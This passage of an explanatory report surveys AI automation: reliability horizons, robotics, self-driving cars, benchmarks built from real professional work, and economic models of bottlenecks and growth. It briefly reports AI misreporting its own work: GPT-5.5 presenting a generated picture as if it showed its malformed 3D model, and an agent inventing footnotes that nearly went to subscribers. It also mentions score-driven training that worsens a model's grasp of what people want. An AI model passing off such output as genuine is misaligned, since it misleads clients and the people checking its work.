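If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. If k is below 1, failures become rarer as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, or ten doublings behind, and the lag grows to three years at the current pace. The systems that Bengio and colleagues described in late 2025 fit a k of 0.6 better than a constant failure rate. Their 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, while their 50% horizon implies about 20 minutes if k is 0.6 and just over 40 if the failure rate is constant.

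Ord still concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and in Ord's example it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long, close to what the constant rate predicts. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require hundreds of attempts, and the tasks themselves would have to be free of errors, because a few broken tasks would look the same as a 1% failure rate.

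The average failure rate can also fall during a test without agents becoming more careful as they work. Suppose a model is well suited to half the tasks and poorly suited to the other half. It fails most of the unsuitable tasks early, so the attempts still running later are mostly on suitable ones, and the average failure rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon fit this explanation.

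Retries could greatly shorten the lag. If attempts were independent and someone could recognise a correct result, at least one of seven attempts with a 50% success rate would succeed 99.2% of the time, and the lag would disappear. But retries don't help with tasks the model always fails, or in work where a mistake does damage before anyone notices it. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also shorten the lag. A model with a 99% horizon of two minutes might need only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings in the table.

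*Agent economics* uses Ord's first formula to argue that lower prices can't make up for poor reliability. An agent that starts again after every failure needs 2<sup>t/h</sup> attempts on average, so its cost per success grows exponentially with task length. If each attempt costs a hundredth of what a person would charge, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to 6.6 times its horizon, and a further tenfold price cut extends this only to 10 times. If k is 0.6, however, the agent is cheaper up to 23 times its horizon even before that cut, so the argument is much weaker if Hamilton is right.

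### Physical skill

Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Videos show what hands do, but not how hard they press. Robots also gather experience in real time and can break things while they practise, and their hardware is still far less sensitive than a human hand. Simulations are faster and safer, but least accurate where objects touch, bend or slip. Generalist AI, an American robotics start-up, said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects. That is about 31 years of continuous experience, which is a huge amount for robotics but very little compared with the text that language models are trained on.

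Factories avoid most of these problems by arranging the work around the machine. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, mostly repeating fixed movements on parts that arrive in the same position. Human-shaped robots made by Figure also did one narrow task at a BMW plant, loading more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months of 2025, according to the company.

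Robots have begun to work in less orderly places. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made plenty of mistakes. In November the company trained its robots with reinforcement learning on their own practice and on human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the robots' output more than doubled and their failure rate roughly halved. Reinforcement learning, which worked for mathematics, therefore also helps with physical work, but scoring an attempt takes minutes of a robot's time, compared with a fraction of a second for a mathematical answer. A household robot that 1X offered for $20,000 that autumn still relied on remote human operators for chores it had not learned. These results are about a year old, and robots have probably improved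 since.

### Self-driving cars

In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert. None finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course the next year, and Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to the technology within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but neither happened.

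Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Waymo kept expanding, and by February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Baidu was running a service of comparable size, mostly in China. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo would give about 21 million a year, compared with the 11 billion trips that Uber arranged worldwide in 2024.

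Driving took so long to automate mainly because it has to be so reliable. The US has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, or one per 16 million five-mile trips. A car that completed 99% of trips safely would be impressive in a demonstration but far too dangerous to sell. In Ord's first model, going from one failure in a hundred trips to one in 16 million takes another 17 doublings, which would take ten years at seven months each. The trend for software may not apply to cars, but the calculation shows how a system can seem nearly finished for a decade before it is reliable enough to use.

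Waymo also made the task easier. It mapped each city in detail, added one area at a time, and employed people to advise cars remotely in situations the software couldn't handle. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The sample was too small to compare deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance. Waymo has therefore completed the last stretch in some cities, about 15 years after the successful desert race, but no system can yet fully replace a person who can drive any car on any road in any weather.

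### Delays or limits

Some people expect the same methods to eventually overcome all of these difficulties. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation shows only what one model could not do on one date, and that since 2019 later models have overcome such limitations within months. Self-driving took much longer but fits the same pattern. People can also make unverifiable work verifiable. Lean has done this for long proofs, which experts once spent months checking by hand. A company does something similar when it writes better tests or records which of its decisions turned out well.

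Others think current training can't teach models to do some kinds of work. In their view, reinforcement learning makes models better at tasks developers can score, but the improvement carries over only weakly to other tasks. The TASTE results fit this view well, since models near the top of general tests scored near chance on TASTE. Mowshowitz's account of Astra suggests that training a model harder on scores can even make it worse at understanding what people want.

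Data could show how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgment. If judgment improves along with other abilities, scores on tests such as TASTE should rise with each generation of models, even when developers have not trained for them. If it does not, the scores should stay near chance while the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps climbing. The November rerun suggests that judgment is not improving in this way, while METR's evaluation-design task suggests that it is. Both are small, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

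The case that an obstacle will only delay automation is strongest for reliability and physical skill, because both have improved with more training and better engineering, and developers can usually tell when a system fails. Unwritten knowledge and learning on the job may require a new method, although companies can also reorganise work to depend on them less. The best candidate for a real limit is work whose results appear only after years, since developers can't train a model on thousands of attempts at a ten-year plan. However, people also learn such work without thousands of attempts. They develop their judgment from a few cases of their own and many that they hear or read about, and models have already read about far more cases than any person.

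## What tests on real work show about whole jobs

By early 2026 the best AI models could match or beat professionals on most office assignments that came with complete instructions. But in July the best agent could finish only about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Researchers built both tests from work people do for a living, so the results are more direct evidence about automation than exam scores are.

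### Office assignments with complete instructions

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. The average task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

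Other professionals from the same occupation then compare a model's work with an expert's, with both unlabeled. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The score is the share of comparisons in which they consider the model's work at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, in autumn 2025, with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Graders preferred that model's work in 60% of comparisons, preferred the expert's in 26%, and called the rest ties.

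GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, ranks newer models by having another AI model compare their work. According to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review*, Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 in June and GPT-5.5 had 1,769. By the usual formula for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 72% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. But this version includes no human work, so its ratings don't measure how far either model is ahead of a professional.

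### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, collected mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web games. On average they took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its version as the commissioned work.

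In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from July 2026. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. With only 240 projects, random variation alone gives the top score a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

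Part of the rise came from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each result until it accepted the work or the money ran out. But Opus 4.8 had these advantages too, and Fable 5 still did almost twice as well, so the models themselves must have improved a lot.

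Fable 5 might not have saved the clients money. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted result would have cost about $950, 50% more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was probably well below the limit, and a client who knew in advance which projects suited AI would pay much less for each accepted result.

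### Code that a maintainer would merge

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode in June 2026 to test whether AI can write code that a project would keep. The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to merge, or make part of the project. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks about their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines hidden software tests with the maintainer's own criteria for correctness, style and fit with the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

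Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Fable 5 came out a day later and scored 29.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark of real software problems that relies on automated tests. FrontierCode's tasks may also be harder, so differences in code quality may not explain the whole 51-point gap.

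Cognition released version 2.0 in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in the company's comparison. Because the test changed, the rise from 29.3% may be larger or smaller than the real improvement.

| Test | Average human time | First top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, graded by professionals | 7 hours | 47.6%, autumn 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
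| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| FrontierCode | Not published | 13.4%, June 2026 | 49.1% on version 2.0, November 2026 |

### Why complete projects are harder

In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. The RLI's longer projects explain only part of the gap. A 29-hour project is about as long as four GDPval tasks, and a model with an independent 74% chance on each would get all four right 30% of the time, well above 4%. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the RLI does not fall as projects get longer. Agents finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at jobs a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording.

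Much of the difference comes from files and formats. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet, while an RLI project may need a 3D model, matching images and a video that all show the same object. An agent has to open these files in the right programs and notice what is wrong. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model, then supplied an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. Better instructions can fix some such weaknesses. Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs in GDPval until a prompt telling the model to check its work visually eliminated them.

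Models' performance also depends on how much context they are given. GDPval's prompts contain everything a model needs, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the company Mercor, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. Its tasks take a person only about two hours, yet the best model in February scored 30%. Brand and Burnham point out that Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the unrelated files are not the only reason for the low score.

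A client's standard is also hard to write down. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. AI graders have trouble applying that standard too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. A company that relied on such a judge would ship a lot of work its customers would reject.

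None of these tests lets a client change the instructions halfway through, which makes them easier than real work in one way. But they also don't let an agent ask what the client meant or correct a draft after a complaint. A freelancer can usually do both, so some of the rejected projects might have been accepted after one round of comments.

### Trying to automate one's own job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are poor early warnings of automation. GDPval was among the most careful and expensive attempts to provide such a warning, but models matched its experts within months, while the economic effects of AI remained small. The essay argues that benchmarks fall short because researchers need tasks they can run and score regularly, which favours clean, self-contained work.

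The essay proposes that people in many occupations pick three tasks they do regularly, spend a little time getting AI to do each one, and record what goes wrong. They should then forecast when they would actually use the result, and repeat the exercise as models improve. Its author tried this with the best agents of early 2026.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
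|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | So many small errors that the author would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

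The author also changed the instructions for the newsletter article, giving Claude about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared and the writing stayed stilted.

Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, that would not show when the author's job will end, because people move on to whatever AI still does badly. If Claude could write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Predicting a job's automation from when AI will master a few of its tasks therefore tends to give too early a date. Brand and Burnham similarly expect that high benchmark scores will lead people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

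The proposal gives up a lot of rigour for realism. The person who judges the work also has a job at stake, knows that a machine did it, and may be bad at using agents. The forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The one for the website assumed that time horizons would reach about a day by the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours that same month. Still, a few hundred such diaries from lawyers, accountants and nurses would cover parts of work that no benchmark includes.

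### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT tested AI on a much wider range of occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They contrast two ways automation could spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a small set of tasks, then does the same on the next set. In a rising tide, it gradually improves at almost all tasks at once.

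The researchers started with the O\*NET list of tasks and kept the 63% on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short assignments containing all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

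The first results, from March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,205 ratings. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, leading models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. By then, their success rate ranged from roughly 79% on five-minute tasks to 60% on 24-hour tasks, a small drop for such a large increase in length. If the trend continued, models would reach success rates of 80 to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029.

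In July Mertens and colleagues updated the study with 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Task length affected success even less than before. From a 60% success rate, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by only 6.6 percentage points. The team now projected success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030, or 85 to 96% for work as good as an average employee's. They consider this a fast scenario, because limits on computing power or on new methods could slow progress.

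The slope for METR's software tasks is four times as steep. The table applies both slopes to a hypothetical model that succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and shows the effect of a tenfold increase in its time horizon.

| Task length | Rising tide, before | Rising tide, after | METR's slope, before | METR's slope, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 57% | 50% | 75% |
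| 40 hours | 43% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The same growth in the horizon raises the success rate on four-hour tasks by 25 percentage points with METR's slope, but by only 7 with the flatter one. This is why success rates in the July study rise by just 8 to 10 points a year even though horizons double every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data.

The two patterns imply different kinds of stall. If automation comes in waves and capability then plateaus, AI will have taken over almost all of the shorter tasks and very few of the longest ones. People could specialise in the tasks that were left, though they would get little warning if progress resumed. With a rising tide, there is no such dividing line, because models already do many hard tasks acceptably and still fail at some easy ones. Automation would then be more likely to stall on reliability. AI could attempt nearly every task, but someone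 would need to check the results.

Such a stall could last a long time. If AI had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the 18 or 19 tasks in an average occupation, it would have only a 14% chance of completing them all on the first try. Even with a 97% chance at each task, it would complete them all only 57% of the time. At the study's pace, going from 50% to 99% success on the same task would take about 12 years. Ord's simplest model, with METR's latest doubling time, gave a little under two years. The 12-year estimate is based on models no newer than August 2025, so it doesn't reflect any faster progress since then.

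The study's design may understate how much success rates fall as tasks get longer. One week-long assignment is to plan a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturer. A person would spend much of that week consulting people and working out details, while the model only had to write a convincing plan of up to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should lower scores most on long tasks and so make the decline steeper, but that depends on the raters expecting a week's worth of detail.

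Disagreement between raters could also make success appear to fall less steeply with task length. If a fifth of verdicts were wrong at random, a true fall from 90% to 50% would look like a fall from 74% to 50%. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise in the ratings matters much, and calculate that errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference from METR. They think the kind of work is a better explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have definite answers. The RLI results support this explanation, because the RLI requires finished products and its scores also show no decline with task length. But those scores are much lower, which suggests that AI succeeds far less often than the MIT figures imply.

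### Work outside the tests

None of these tests includes physical work. In the MIT study, models had their highest success rate of any occupation group, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, because they only had to do the written part of the work, such as a report, and a mechanic would still have to fix the machine.

The tests also leave out most work with other people. The RLI excludes team jobs such as project management, and tutoring and other projects that involve talking to the client. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval omits tasks that need communication between people, confidential personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In one assignment in the MIT study, based on helping students outside class, the model has to outline a 30-minute tutoring session, and a good outline counts as success even though no student has learned anything.

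No one has to live with the results of these tests, either. When an agent fails, an evaluator marks the project as rejected and moves on to the next one. While ChatGPT's agent was copying the newsletter for Epoch AI, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent an article with invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The author stepped in and the article was not sent, but someone had to be watching the agent.

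## How unautomated tasks hold back the rest of the economy

Suppose a worker needs ten hours to write a report, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. Each report still takes an hour of the worker's time, so output per worker rises at most tenfold. If the worker also has to spend ten minutes checking each hour of work that AI took over, a report takes two and a half hours and output rises only fourfold. Better AI would then help only if it took over part of the last hour or needed less checking.

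In general, if AI takes over a share s of the work, output per worker can rise at most by a factor of:

1/(1 − s)

Output can grow at most 2-fold when AI does half the work, 10-fold at 90% and 100-fold at 99%. Whether it grows that much depends on demand. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that there might instead be less work to do and fewer people doing it. If each worker can write ten times as many reports but customers want only twice as many, two workers can replace ten.

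### When the scarcest task limits output

The formula assumes that every report needs all ten hours' worth of work in fixed proportions. An economy is more flexible, because people can often use more of what has become cheap and less of something else. The elasticity of substitution measures this flexibility. It is close to zero for a bakery's flour and oven time but very high for two brands of flour.

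The formula that Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and computing power also works for machine and human work. With unequal weights, and e as the elasticity, it is:

output = (s × M<sup>r</sup> + (1 − s) × H<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>, where r = (e − 1)/e

M is the amount of machine work, H is the amount of human work, and s is the share of spending that goes to machine work at the start. M, H and output all start at 1. (When e is 1, output is M<sup>s</sup> × H<sup>1−s</sup>.) The table assumes that s is one third and that H stays at 1.

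| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the machine work | Output with 1,000 times | Output with unlimited machine work | Machines' share of spending at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | No limit | 33% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 126 | No limit | 61% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machine and human work is 0.5, a tenfold increase in machine work raises output most of the way to its limit, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Output can then grow much further only with more human work, which has become the scarcest input. If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work.

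The last column shows the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When the elasticity is below 1, machine work gets cheaper faster than people buy more of it, so its share of spending falls. In the first row, that share drops from 33% to 5%, and human work takes the other 95% even though it is done the same way as before. This slows growth even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, because each part of the economy contributes to growth in proportion to its share of spending. If machine work grows by 30% a year and human work by 1%, output grows by about 11% a year while machines account for a third of spending, but by only 2.4% once they account for 5%.

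The table leaves out one source of growth. In the ten-hour job, the worker used the nine saved hours to write more reports. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a limit that includes both effects, for an economy in which workers move to the remaining tasks and machine work becomes unlimited:

(1/(1 − s))<sup>1/(1 − e)</sup>

When e is close to zero, this gives the same limit as the ten-hour job. If machines take over 90% of tasks and e is 0.5, output per worker can rise a hundredfold, because workers do ten times as much of each remaining task and abundant machine work multiplies the result by another ten. The ten-hour job's limit is therefore the strictest. These limits disappear when s reaches 100%.

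### O-rings and attention

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, a product needs many steps, and its value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together. One bad step can ruin the whole product, and good work on one step is worth more when the others are reliable. If the rest of a machine works only half the time, raising the last part's reliability from 80% to 90% raises the chance that the machine works from 40% to 45%. If the rest always works, the same improvement raises that chance from 80% to 90%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps therefore makes the remaining human ones more valuable.

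Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied Kremer's model to AI in 2026. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that they assume a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks and that quality rises in proportion to time spent. Take a job with two tasks of five hours each. If AI takes over one, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other and do it twice as well. Output doubles if AI is as good as the worker was, and stays the same if AI is only half as good. Imas calls this the focus effect, and it means that AI can raise output even if it does its task somewhat worse than the worker did.

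The assumption about quality is optimistic. A lawyer with more time for strategy may well serve clients better, but an accountant who spends ten hours on a one-hour task won't do it ten times as well. The focus effect should therefore be largest where workers are now too rushed to do a task properly.

### Steady growth with ever fewer human tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds the Baumol effect into a model of the whole economy. In the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. If that fraction is 2%, half of today's human tasks remain after 34 years and a tenth after 114. The limit 1/(1 − s) then rises by about 2% a year, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

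Machines' share of income rises as they take over more tasks but falls as their work gets cheaper. In the paper's main example, the two effects eventually balance, leaving machines' owners with about a third of income and workers with two thirds. Output grows steadily, and automation continues without stalling as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tested a similar model on American data and used it to simulate the future. They call the scarce tasks weak links. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which in their model must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, usually estimated at 0.3 to 0.7. They also note that the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth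 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

This is good evidence that cheap computing alone doesn't transform an economy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier computers could not do most of the tasks that held output back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* itself finds that growth has come mostly from using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had used machines only for the tasks already automated by 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. They call this measurement heroic, and their results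 depend heavily on it. By their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI did a fixed set of tasks without limit or cost. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level with 0.75. Because the result depends so heavily on the elasticity, the 19% is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

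The 19% figure also leaves out anything that people who now do cognitive work could produce by switching to other tasks. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, labour on those tasks would double and output would rise by about 48%. In practice many would need years of retraining, so the gain would start closer to 19%.

A permanent limit would matter more in the long run. Suppose 5% of tasks always need people, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95% would raise output to 3.6 times its old level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

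In their simulations, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American business as a whole. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

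### Chains of steps

These models treat tasks as separate, but a worker usually does them in order. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person needs to check only the last result. For example, a data scientist might define the question, let AI find and analyse the data and draft a report, then check the draft and present it.

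Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI does the first and third of three steps correctly 90% of the time, but the middle one only 60% of the time. Each check takes 20 minutes, and AI's retries add no other time. On its own, the middle step would take a person 15 minutes, while getting it right with AI would take an average of 33 minutes of checking.

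| Who does the middle step | Average human time for all three steps |
|---|---|
| A person, with separate checks on the first and third steps | 59 minutes |
| AI, with one check at the end | 41 minutes |

AI gets the whole chain right less than half the time, but the company saves two rounds of human work. A step that looks like a bottleneck on its own may therefore stop being one when the steps next to it are easy to automate. But if the steps that AI does badly are scattered through a job, they break up the chains, and the company gains less than the share of automatable steps would suggest.

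The model also predicts that gains will come in jumps. Better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps, at which point the company reorganises the work. Productivity growth could therefore pause while AI improves steadily. To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure scores with data on what people use Claude for. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps next to it, and workflows whose exposed steps were scattered used AI less. These are correlations, and for part of the data a language model guessed the order of the steps, but the pattern also appeared in business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order.

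### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average cost saving on that work. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of work by value, that using it would be profitable for 23% of that, and that it would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying these three figures gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade.

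Acemoglu then separated easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones. Hard tasks depend on context and lack such a measure, so AI has less to learn from. With smaller savings on hard tasks, the estimate fell to about 0.53%.

The distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better than the numbers. By late 2026 models had improved greatly on tasks that a program can score, while the evidence on tasks that need judgment was mixed. But the savings assumed in those numbers came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer service, and agents now finish many long software tasks on their own. The 23% figure came from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for its own system, whereas one language model can serve millions of firms at once.

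If AI instead affected the full 20% of work within ten years and halved its labour costs, the same method would give a gain of about 5%, or half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who disputed some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024, calculated 0.7 points a year. A gain of that size would be large for one technology but far short of explosive growth. But the method works only for fairly small changes, and Acemoglu's estimate left out any speed-up of science. That omission is harder to justify now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics.

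### Whether there is a hardest task

Korinek and Suh ask what happens as automation approaches the last tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they measure by the computing power a machine would need. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity.

If task complexity has a maximum, the automation threshold passes it in finite time and machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh think there might be a maximum, because a human brain has limited computing capacity. They simulate full automation after 5 years and after 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. They find growth about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain unautomated. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take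 over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, and output and wages rise forever.

Automation doesn't stall permanently in either case, because the threshold keeps rising. It would stall only if AI capability plateaued, which here means that the threshold stops rising. But automation could slow for a long time if few tasks lie just above the threshold. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of cognitive work, and a long tail of harder tasks remains.

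The model's weakness is that it ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty. Some tasks are hard for AI because nobody can score the result or nobody has written down the necessary knowledge, and more computing power doesn't directly fix either problem. Korinek and Suh suggest that some tasks might also remain because society may choose to reserve the work of judges or priests for people.

Workers who are needed for the last tasks will not necessarily be well paid. In one example, an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. By then, so many people are competing for so few tasks that labour is no longer scarce. If capital then accumulates quickly enough, labour can become scarce again and wages can recover, as they do in the long-tail scenario.

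### Growth that no longer depends on people

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks which tasks growth needs. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. Possible examples are energy production, logistics and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, such as crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

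The argument assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, however large, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. If people still did all of one bottleneck task, the value of doing more of it would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, and would at some point exceed the cost of the computing needed to automate it. AI would therefore eventually take over every bottleneck. Supplementary work might stay with people because its value never rises enough to justify the computing.

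Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows faster than computing power, but without exploding. People can still work, but no employer will pay them more than the computing needed for AI to do the same job would cost. Total wages are at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

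*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) states Restrepo's conclusion more firmly than Restrepo does. He calls it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may never be automated, and his paper doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary, meaning not essential to growth. The paper's main result is that AI would eventually take over all bottleneck work, so any work still done by people would not hold back growth.

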